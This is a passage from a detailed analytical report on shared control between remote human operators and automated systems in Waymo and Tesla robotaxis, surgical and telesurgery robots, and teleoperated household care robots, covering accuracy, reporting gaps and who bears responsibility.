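Letting the car refuse advice is valuable when its sensors provide separate evidence against that advice, because the car can then catch the remote assistant's mistake. In a video that McNamara cites, a remote assistant suggests a route and the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Motional's cars likewise will not follow a suggested path with an object in it.

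On East Oltorf Street, the agent's answer directly addressed the software's query, which was whether the bus's signals were active. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software put the probability that they were active at 60 percent, and that agents answer such queries correctly 99 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to about 1.5 percent. From a starting point of 95 percent, it would still fall to about 16 percent. It would stay above 50 percent only if it had started above 99 percent, and at that level the software would have little reason to send a query.

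A car that acts on the likelier possibility will almost never refuse an answer it needed, but it could act more cautiously. If passing an active school bus is a thousand times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability of active signals is above about 0.1 percent. If that probability were 1.5 percent after one agent answered "No", the car would wait and ask another agent. A second "No" would lower it to about 0.015 percent if the two agents' errors were independent, but they might not be, since both agents would be looking at the same video.

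McNamara wrote that Waymo's software may contact remote assistance as an extra check even when it could proceed with confidence, so a request does not prove that the software was unsure. That hardly helps Waymo here, because the software's ability to refuse the advice gave little protection if it was unsure. If it was confident that the signals were active, it had grounds to refuse but did not.

Markey's staff were right to doubt the companies' assurances after this event, but Waymo had promised only that its ADS would refuse path suggestions that were unsafe in real-time conditions, not that it would detect every false statement about what a signal means. A reader of the letters could easily have thought the promise covered both.

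The agent gave a wrong answer to a direct question and so was at least part of the cause, but whether it is fair to blame the agent depends on what the video showed. McNamara told Markey that Waymo imposes "instant decertification" on agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return, so the agent in Novi may well have been decertified that day. He described no equivalent for the people who write the prompts, though Markey had asked only about remote staff. The developers had more time than the agent to consider what would happen after a wrong "No", and only they could have made the car rely less on the agent's answer.

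### School buses after the software fix

Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of a software defect, which could cause this without a wrong answer from a remote adviser. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo said that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo said it had updated them all by mid-November 2025. The event on East Oltorf Street happened about two months later.

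NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo passed the extended arm of a school bus. The agency thought it very likely that there had been similar cases, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. On 9 November 2026 it opened a second inquiry, into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

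Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it.

The right remedy depends on how many of the 25 violations involved a remote agent, which the public doesn't know. A software update that keeps a stopped car from restarting too early won't stop a car that restarts because an agent told it the signals were off. If most of the later violations happened that way, Waymo needs a better question for its agents, better-trained agents or software that requires stronger evidence before the car moves. NHTSA intends to determine the causes of the incidents that followed the update. The NTSB is separately investigating the events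 in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It still calls its account preliminary and has not stated a probable cause.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's filings with NHTSA describe crashes that happened while a remote person was driving. Details of the first three come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

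| Crash | Why a remote driver took over | What happened | Did the operator field show a remote driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The ADS would not go forward, and the safety monitor asked for support | The car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph | No |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The car hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph | No |
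| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out | The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph | Yes |

The Houston crash caused only property damage. Both Austin crashes happened at speeds below the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey, so the limit would not have prevented them, though it presumably keeps such crashes mild.

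By late November 2026, the number of crashes with a remote driver at the controls had risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover. Motorhead does not describe the two later crashes individually. The five crashes make up about 12 percent of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025.

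Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's remark that every reported intervention ended in one reveals nothing about the interventions that went well. Motorhead's comparison with Waymo and Zoox has a similar weakness. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports those two companies have filed since 2021 describes a remote person driving, but neither company lets its remote staff drive in normal service. The comparison does not show how often advice from their remote staff contributed to a crash.

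Remote driving may become more important to Tesla with the Cybercab, which the company put into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A police officer can get into a stranded Model Y and drive it out of the way, but that will be difficult with a Cybercab, so remote driving, Tesla's last resort, may become the first practical option.

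### How a form can list the software as engaged while a person drives

Tesla reported all five remote-driving crashes with its ADS "verified engaged", although the narratives describe a human at the controls. The rules allow for an innocent explanation of what looks like an error or an evasion.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. It counts the ADS as engaged if someone tried to give it control during that period, even if the system rejected the attempt. Because this definition is meant to identify crashes the regulator should hear about, meeting it does not establish who was steering at the moment of impact.

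Suppose the Houston car's software had been in charge until 20 seconds before the car hit the stump. The operator would have done all the driving that led to the collision, but the ADS would still count as engaged because it had been active within 30 seconds of the crash. If she had driven for 40 seconds without trying to hand back control, the crash might not have been reportable. A remote driver going 10 mph covers about 134 metres in 30 seconds, so the data may be missing remote-driving crashes that happened too long after the handoff. This depends on how Tesla applies the definition, since it may treat the ADS as engaged for the whole of a remote session.

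SAE International's standard, by contrast, does not classify remote driving as automated driving, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) notes. The same 20 seconds can therefore count as an ADS crash for the regulator and as human driving under the standard the regulator bases its levels of automation on. Someone who uses the "engaged" field to judge Tesla's software will attribute to it five crashes in which a person was steering.

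The form also records the type of driver or operator. For Houston, Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" for the first time. According to Motorhead, two of the five reports have no remote operator marked. That matches the two earlier Austin crashes, so Tesla has apparently marked a remote operator for every such crash since.

Until May 2026, the public could not have corrected for the omissions. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for crash narratives, and Tesla had done so for every one. The public field also didn't list a remote operator, so the July 2025 crash looked like any other collision with a fence. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 of its narratives. Electrek judged that most of them made Tesla's software look better, because other drivers had caused the crashes.

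Even the Houston narrative is ambiguous about who was driving. Tesla wrote that the car entered the slope "while the ADS was being supported remotely", which suggests that the software was driving with some help. But in the next sentence, Tesla described the operator as recovering the vehicle and making contact with the stump. Tesla also called this person a "remote assistance operator", although SAE International's definitions don't count driving as assistance.

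### Mode confusion, misperception or a poor question

The agent's "No" was false whoever was driving, so it was not mode confusion. The agent probably misperceived the bus, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. A clearer question would have helped prevent a misreading, and one that directed the agent's attention to the stop arms might also have helped the agent perceive the bus correctly.

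The agent may also have believed that the car would check any answer against its own sensors, while the software relied on the agent for that check, so that neither provided the safeguard. This would be a mistake about authority, even if it was clear who was steering. No published evidence shows that this happened, but Waymo's assurances that its cars can refuse bad advice would encourage that belief among its staff.

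The Houston crash was an understandable misperception. The operator knew who was driving but did not see a stump that Tesla called hidden. The two Austin crashes are harder to classify because the narratives are brief. An operator could drive up a kerb into a fence because of misjudged distance on a screen, delayed video or clumsy steering. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that an operator thought the ADS was still in control.

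However, an operator who knows who is steering could still be wrong about what else the car is doing. Steakley described limits on speed and acceleration during remote driving, and checks on the connection. She did not say whether the car will brake by itself for a fence that the operator has missed. If it won't, an operator who expects it to will not drive carefully enough. A report that records only the speed and the object struck would not reveal this kind of mode confusion.

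Responsibility is easier to assign for Tesla's crashes than for the event on East Oltorf Street, because one person was steering and Tesla employed that person, set the limits and decided that remote driving was an acceptable way to free a car. An operator who could not have seen the stump deserves little blame for hitting it, but Tesla should plainly still pay for the damage.

### What the missing rates leave unknown

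The companies have a serious reply to these concerns. According to McNamara, Waymo had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. For a passenger deciding whether to ride, that figure matters more than anything else in the letters. Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. McNamara also said that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have been falling.

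The injury figure measures the whole system, including remote staff, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from the software alone. The claim about requests also doesn't show how much the cars depend on agents, because the remaining requests are likely to be harder. Even if a car resolves nine out of ten questions by itself, it may still need an agent to answer the other one correctly.

Published figures put only a loose limit on how often the cars consult agents. At the 20 seconds per answer assumed earlier, Waymo's 70 agents could give at most about 2.1 million answers a week. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so agents can't be answering more than about once every two miles. The cars could be consulting them anywhere from several times on a typical trip to so rarely that a passenger could ride for years without an agent's help.

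Motional reported what share of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but not how often remote interactions occurred. The share was about 90 percent in 2022 and is now about 6 percent. If Motional started with 100 interactions and the 10 that concerned other problems stayed the same, the total has fallen to about 11. But the share would also be 6 percent if the 90 obstacle cases had stayed the same and the others had risen from 10 to 1,410. Both scenarios fit the percentages, though Motional's account of better lane changes makes the first far more plausible.

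It is unclear how safe Tesla's remote driving is, because we don't know how often its staff drive remotely. Five crashes in 50 remote drives would be alarming, but five in 50,000 might be a lower rate than most people manage in a car park. Federal crash data do not help, because companies are not required to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order also covers only crashes, so it did not apply to the incident on East Oltorf Street, which involved no collision.

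The agents' accuracy is unknown for the same reason. Without a count of the questions about school buses and of the wrong answers, no one can tell whether the error rate is closer to one in 10,000, which would be impressive, or one in 20, which would be alarming.

Even a published rate of requests would be hard to interpret, because a company can lower it by improving its software or by letting the software drive on when it is less certain. On East Oltorf Street, letting the software drive on could have sent the car past the bus without the car consulting anyone, and this would have slightly lowered Waymo's request rate.

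## Surgical robots: the surgeon, the bedside team and the machine

In robotic surgery a person does nearly all of the steering, whereas robotaxi companies mostly keep their remote staff away from it. On the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and sees a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. She moves two hand controls, and the machine copies the movements of her hands, wrists and fingers with small instruments inserted through short incisions. She uses pedals to switch the hand controls to the camera or to another arm. An assistant and a nurse at the bedside change the instruments and can reach the patient at once, which the surgeon can't do from the console. In road-vehicle terms she is a remote driver, though she is usually in the same room as the patient. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in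 *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put the number of da Vinci operations in 2025 at about 3.15 million.

### Levels of autonomy

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy because medical robots had no scale like the one for road vehicles.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows her movements, perhaps scaled down | Controls everything |
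| 1 | Adds mechanical guidance, such as resistance at a boundary | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Says where, starts it, watches and intervenes if needed |
| 3 | Works out strategies and carries one out | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as she would a trainee |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

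The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for responsibility. Up to level 1, the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. From level 2 onwards, the robot continues unless she interrupts it, so she can cause harm by doing nothing.

Very few robots in hospitals have taken that step. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 robots that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared between 2015 and 2023, some of them older machines with new abilities. The surgeon had continuous control of 42. Four could perform a preprogrammed task, three could also plan for the individual patient (Level 3), and none went further. The FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. *Surgical robots are gaining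 autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Level 3 therefore appears to be the highest level reached as of 2026, with most machines well below it, although a machine cleared since 2023 could be an exception.

The autonomy level assigned to a surgical robot depends on the scale. Yang and colleagues put a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1, the lowest on their scale. *Surgery 4.0* rates automatic bone milling at level 4, but Lee and colleagues rate it at level 3. Level 3 fits Yang and colleagues' wording better, because the surgeon has approved the plan and the robot makes no medical decision while it cuts.

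Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which reflects its view that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every instrument. Lee and colleagues note that this makes the surgeon entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. They doubt that the approach will suit more autonomous machines, and it already fits poorly when a robot mills bone while the surgeon watches. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing, so for many of them the surgeon is responsible for a machine whose maker did not have to show how it performs on patients.

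### Handing a step to the machine

One of the level 3 machines, the TSolution One, plans how to shape a bone for a hip or knee implant and then mills it. The surgeon decides whether to accept the plan, then watches a monitor and the cutter. If she stops the robot partway, she has to be ready to finish shaping the bone with ordinary tools. Bone keeps its shape while she gets them, whereas soft tissue moves and bleeds. Lee and colleagues also list cleared robots that automate work on soft tissue. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete, and the ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. Researchers are now trying policies that learn from recordings of surgeons how to grasp and cut tissue, so far on animals and animal organs.

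Yee and colleagues trained a policy on recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from four rabbits, then let it operate on four other live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with those in the recordings, gave control to the policy and could take it back at any moment. In three rabbits the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds and without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the robot's left arm was in an awkward joint position at the handoff. A program that guards the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The failed handoff did no harm because this check came before the policy's first movement. All four rabbits survived the following week.

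The surgeon also still had to tell the policy, by keypress, which of four phases the operation had reached. Yee and colleagues had built software to work this out from the video, but on the day it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. In their earlier simulations, the policy reached the site and closed its jaws on tissue in 81 percent of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25 percent when given the software's guesses. The policy relied on the keypress about as heavily as the kerb robot relied on its operator's mark, even though the keypress looks like advice. The rabbits were better protected than the pedestrian, because five conditions had to hold before current could flow, including a closed jaw and an interlock in the operator's hands.

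The surgeon's power to take back control "at any moment" is also limited by reaction time. The policy applied current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each animal. A surgeon who took 1.5 seconds to react, the figure assumed earlier for a remote driver, would interrupt a three-second burn halfway through.

### A robot that corrects itself

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a more autonomous system, but not on live animals. The system ran a da Vinci robot through the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It succeeded on all eight, and nobody intervened.

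SRT-H consists of two models. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planning model turns the latest camera images into an instruction in words every three seconds, and a second model converts the instruction into movement. When the planner detects a mistake, it replaces the task instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The researchers trained both models on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some of these, according to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover.

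ZME Science reported that the robot corrected itself about six times per 17-step procedure. In one recorded case, the clip applier moved to clip both tubes instead of one, and the planner redirected it. The robot still paused for people to load clips and swap instruments. The project page argues that autonomous systems should also stay easy for people to interrupt and guide, for example with spoken corrections.

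Eight successes are encouraging but too few to show that the failure rate is low. A robot that failed three times in ten would still succeed on eight gallbladders in a row about 6 percent of the time. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. In a comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41 percent longer.

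If a surgeon supervised such a robot, its ability to correct itself would create a problem that did not arise in the experiment. Suppose she sees the clip applier drifting towards the wrong tube. She can stop the robot, or wait up to three seconds for the planner's next instruction. After a few hundred successful corrections she will probably wait, for the same reason that operators stop checking plans that are almost always sound. But the robot cannot correct a wrong cut, and a hospital that blamed her for waiting would be blaming her for a habit she had formed by working with the robot. It would be fairer to have the robot ask for her approval before every cut and correct missed grasps on its own.

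### When the connection fails

In telesurgery the console is in another building, sometimes in another country. A local surgeon stands by to take over if the connection fails. The best evidence comes from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the first randomised trial in the field. Earlier studies, such as the phase I trial in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had no comparison group.

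The trial took place at five Chinese hospitals from December 2023 to June 2024. It enrolled 72 patients with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. Surgeons operated on 32 of them from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away and on 31 from a console on site. The other nine withdrew, mostly because they did not trust the Chinese robot or telesurgery. The average network round trip took 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the route. No remote operation had to switch to the local surgeon. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised, delaying the operation by three days.

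The trial shows that telesurgery over dedicated lines can be reliable in expert hands. It is less informative about rare failures. If 9 percent of remote operations needed a local takeover, a run of 32 without one would still happen about one time in 20. The surgical teams judged success themselves, though against criteria fixed in advance, and the paper lists the robot's manufacturer among its author affiliations. Wang and colleagues write that the switch to the backup console "can be rapid", which is plausible, but the connection never failed, so the trial did not test that handoff.

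If the connection had gone dead, the local surgeon would have had to decide alone. A connection that slowly gets worse is harder to handle, because the remote surgeon may feel that she can manage while the local surgeon would rather take over early. During the trial, a team monitored the delay and could warn both surgeons. The surgeons also talked over a separate wireless network, so they could probably still have agreed on a handover if the control line had failed.

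The patient's condition depends on when the connection fails. In 13 of the 15 remote kidney operations, the surgeon blocked the artery that supplies the kidney, and the median time without blood was 16 minutes. If the connection fails during that time, the instruments stop but the kidney is still without blood. The local surgeon has to sit down at the backup console, work out what the remote surgeon has finished, and then complete the repair or release the artery. Because a stopped surgical robot may leave the patient in a state that can't last, stopping is not a fallback state in the way it is for a robotaxi, which can usually wait for help once it has pulled over.

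This makes the local surgeon's skill decisive, and it weakens the main argument for telesurgery, which is that it can bring expert surgeons to places that have none. Where no local surgeon could do the operation, nobody there can safely take over and finish it. The Chinese trial avoided this problem because every hospital had a surgeon good enough to operate remotely, and those at the four provincial hospitals did so on patients in Beijing. A rural hospital would benefit more from telesurgery but would have a worse fallback.

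Smaller studies cover longer distances and settings with fewer resources. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres, with an average delay of 164 milliseconds in four consecutive cases. The network did not fail and the local surgeon never had to take over. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes five operations with an average delay of 12 milliseconds. The team converted one of them, so a fast connection evidently does not remove the need for somebody who can take over.

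How much delay is safe remains uncertain. *From Concept to Clinical Practice*, a report of a remote hernia repair, cites a suggested limit of 200 milliseconds. The slowest reading between Asia and the Middle East, 196.8 milliseconds, was just under that limit. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres per second, the speed limit on the arms that operated on the rabbits, travels 2.4 millimetres in 47.5 milliseconds and 8.2 millimetres in 164. Surgeons move far more slowly near a blood vessel, which is presumably why the longer delay caused no trouble. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* whether current clinical claims about delay are too optimistic. The question is fair because the evidence comes from so few patients and mostly excellent networks.

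On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel removed a patient's prostate in Florida, operating the robot from a hospital 35 miles away. WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026) describes this as the first robotic telesurgery trial in the United States. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) cautions that the study does not establish that the system is safe or effective.

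### When the robot fails

A malfunction can force the team to abandon the robot and continue by hand, either through the same small incisions or by switching to open surgery. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used language-processing software, with the output checked manually, to sort 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, in a period when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. Teams converted to surgery without the robot in 780 of the reported events, restarted the system in 334 and rescheduled the operation in 270.

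System errors and lost or blurred video made up 7.4 percent of the reports but accounted for 59 percent of the conversions and 82 percent of the restarts. A surgeon can't operate without a view of the patient. Reports of broken instrument pieces falling into the patient were twice as common, but these incidents seldom ended the robotic part of the operation because the surgeon could remove the fragment with the remaining instruments.

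The robot's software limits the surgeon's options by classing faults as recoverable or non-recoverable. After a recoverable fault, she can restart the robot or convert to surgery without it, but after a non-recoverable one she can only choose how to continue without it. Either way, the patient is under anaesthetic with instruments inside, and may be bleeding. To convert, the assistant has to withdraw the instruments and clear the robot's arms while the surgeon leaves the console and scrubs. Unlike in the other handoffs, control goes to people who have been beside the patient all along, so a team that has practised this one should manage it well.

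Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation that went badly. An electronic component failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon did not convert to non-robotic surgery and carried on with somebody moving the camera by hand. The operation became very long, the gas that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The report also points to poor training and poor troubleshooting procedures for this kind of fault, so the surgeon may have persisted without knowing that the robot could not be recovered. The manufacturer and the hospital could have told her this beforehand.

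The reporting system misses many events, and Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Hospitals that published their own records had to convert because of a failure in 0.9 percent of operations on average. The 780 conversions in the FDA data amount to about 0.045 percent, one twentieth of that rate. Reports per operation rose sharply in 2013, but the manufacturer had changed its reporting practice the year before and the press had taken an interest, so the rise doesn't show that robots became more dangerous. The data also end in 2013, when surgeons were using older machines. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, looked at 546 events with hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during surgery was still the most common complaint, at 55.7 percent.

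### Moving the wrong instrument

A surgeon at a console can also lose track of what her hands control. Suppose she presses a pedal so that her left hand controls the arm holding back the liver. The anaesthetist asks her something, and she forgets that she has switched. When she next moves her left hand to grasp tissue, she moves the arm at the liver instead, perhaps outside the camera's view. This would be mode confusion, which pilots also experience.

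The FDA reports are a poor source of evidence on such errors. Alemzadeh and colleagues list several similar practices that contributed to serious events, including poor handling of the hand controls, poor coordination between hands and feet, and lack of training with particular features, but none of these shows what the surgeon believed she was moving. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 percent of the reports, and the database exists to collect problems with devices, so human errors are less likely to be reported. Among the 410 injury reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues read individually, 62 percent involved a malfunction, 7 percent involved a mistake by the surgeon or staff, and 19 percent gave no usable cause.

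Some mode errors may be recorded as unintended operation, a category that holds 1,078 reports, with 52 injuries and two deaths. It includes instruments that did not respond as well as arms that moved without the surgeon's command. A surgeon who had forgotten pressing the pedal would say that the arm had moved by itself. The published totals include neither the console's log of pedals and hand movements nor the surgeon's account, so readers can't tell from them how common such errors are.

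Telesurgery adds another way to be mistaken about who has control, because two consoles can operate the same arms. If the connection fails and is restored after the local surgeon has taken over, the remote console must stay locked out until both surgeons agree to hand control back. Otherwise the remote surgeon, moving her hands to test whether her screen is live, could move an instrument that her colleague is using.

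### Who has which duty

The Chinese trial offers a practical picture of how people divide the work of a remote operation.

| Party | Task in the trial | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | Consult the local team beforehand, then operate | Touch the patient, or act at all without a connection |
| Local surgeon | Take over at the backup console and finish | Choose the moment at which control arrived |
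| Hospitals | Provide the surgeons, the monitoring and the backup | Control the network between them |
| Manufacturer | Supply the robot and replace faulty parts | Decide who operates |
| Network companies | Provide the dedicated lines | Know what the surgeon was doing when a line failed |

These were tasks in a research protocol, and a court need not divide liability the same way. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about ordinary robotic surgery, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot about its dangers, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. That seems right, because the hospital decides who may use the machine and with how much training. Telesurgery involves two hospitals, and if only one of them bought the robot, the ruling does not make clear what the manufacturer owes the other.

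Regulation leaves a similar gap. Yang and colleagues point out that the FDA regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the medical profession. For future robots that make medical decisions, they suggest that the FDA could certify the design and the profession could license the robot as it licenses surgeons. This division already matters for telesurgery. Because clearance covers a machine and a licence covers one surgeon's competence, neither establishes that a particular pair of surgeons, who may never have worked together, can exchange control in the middle of an operation.

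Suppose the connection fails two minutes after a remote surgeon has blocked the artery to a kidney. The local surgeon has done few kidney operations and takes too long, and the patient loses the kidney. If the signal delay had been climbing for ten minutes and the remote surgeon blocked the artery anyway, she deserves most of the blame. If the connection failed without warning, she did nothing wrong, and the local surgeon had the authority to finish but not the ability. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, he should not bear the blame either. The blame then falls on whoever decided that he was a sufficient backup. The patient's hospital may have assumed that his experience mattered less with an expert at the console, while the remote surgeon's hospital may have assumed that checking his experience was not its job.

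Here the gap comes from an unassigned task, and the two hospitals could close it with a written agreement before the operation. This is harder across borders, where the surgeons hold licences from different countries and a patient may not know where to sue. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* lists legal liability and checking surgeons' credentials among the obstacles to wider use, and calls for surgeons, engineers, lawmakers and hospitals to write international guidelines. Such guidelines would help most by settling who must confirm, before the first incision, that the local surgeon can finish the operation alone.

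## Care and household robots operated from a distance

A surgical patient normally signs a consent form and has a trained team nearby, but someone who lives with a remotely operated robot may have neither. Someone else may have ordered the robot, and the only other person in the room may be an untrained relative. Up to four parties can have some control over a single movement: the person receiving care, a relative or carer in the room, the distant operator and the policy.

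### What is in use

The best-known household case is NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid that the Californian company 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, the robot "works autonomously by default", and the owner can schedule an employee, called a 1X Expert, to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. Owners can also pilot it themselves from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so the remote operator could be a 1X employee or a relative of the person at home.

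The default mode is a poor indicator of how much of the work the robot does by itself. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted that remote staff would do most of it at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimated that any task longer than 30 seconds was probably too much for the robot alone. In a Wall Street Journal test of October 2025, recounted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Børnich said the next day that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. A year later, the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset. 1X planned to reach its first private American customers by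 the end of 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*, but OODA Loop noted that the company had not specified which functions would be autonomous by then.

Tau Robotics instead hires out its robots by the hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) describes a pilot service that charges selected applicants $30 an hour. Tau usually sends two robots, each operated by a person at a central location with some help from AI. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that one customer thought the robot did a solid job. If the $30 covers both robots, it leaves $15 an hour for each operator, before the cost of transporting the robots by minivan. Tau would then have a strong reason to let one person run several robots as soon as the policy is good enough, and handoffs between operator and policy would become more frequent.

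Autonomous policies are improving quickly. Figure, another maker of humanoids, reported in September 2026 that a new pretraining method had raised its robot's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent, according to Token Runner. Figure counts an attempt as a failure if a person has to step in for safety. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose AI model to a set of movement skills, which let a humanoid tidy a kitchen it had never seen and fetch someone's medicine without a remote driver. But with no remote driver, the patient may be the only person there to notice if the robot brings the wrong medicine.

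In hospitals and nursing homes, the established form of remote operation is the telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that a doctor or relative drives during a video call. It can bump into someone or look into the wrong room, but it has no arms. Robots with arms, operated by an outside worker, are still mostly limited to proposals and small trials in these places. An opinion piece in The Robot Report urges 1X to offer its NEO robot to eldercare facilities, among others, for workers miles away to operate, and to be open about when a person is in control. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (October 2025) restrict the robot to the buyer's "personal, domestic use", so a care home could not have ordered one under them.

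In the third arrangement, a disabled person controls a robot arm, mounted on a table or wheelchair, with help from a policy. The person receiving care is also the operator, so no stranger is involved and there is usually no network delay.

### A cup of water

1X sells the NEO robot for chores, and Børnich has said it can't pick up anything hot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The following case is invented, and it involves cool water because of that limit.

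An old man who can no longer lift a cup sits at his kitchen table while his daughter, who has booked an hour of remote help, washes up behind him. An operator in another city steers the robot's hand to the cup and raises it. For the last ten centimetres, the operator switches control of the arm to a policy trained to tilt cups smoothly. The man coughs as the water reaches his lips.

| Moment | Who can stop the motion | Who knows they can |
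|---|---|---|
| The daughter books the session | The daughter, by not booking it | The daughter; her father has no account |
| The operator raises the cup | The operator; the father, if she can hear him | The operator; the father only if he knows someone is listening |
| The policy takes over the arm | The policy, if it has a rule for stopping; the operator, if her controls still work | The operator, if her screen shows who has control |
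| He coughs | The same two; the daughter, by pushing the arm away | Possibly nobody: the daughter assumes the operator has it in hand |
| The arm stops with the cup tilted | Stopping no longer helps, because the water is still running | The operator, if she can see the angle of the cup |

Suppose the water flows at 10 millilitres a second. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way and the 1.5-second response assumed earlier for a remote driver, the operator stops the flow after 1.8 seconds, when 18 millilitres have gone in, a little more than a tablespoon. The daughter has no network delay, but if she also takes 1.5 seconds to respond, 15 millilitres go in. A policy that recognised the cough within 0.2 seconds would have let in only 2 millilitres. In practice, only the software is quick enough, so the most important decision was the developer's choice of whether to make it detect coughs.

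Freezing the arm is a bad fallback when a robot is helping someone drink, as it can be in surgery, because a cup held still at the wrong angle keeps pouring. The robot needs to level the cup and then draw it back slowly enough not to knock the person's teeth, including when the connection drops. A general stop button that cuts power to the motors could make things worse.

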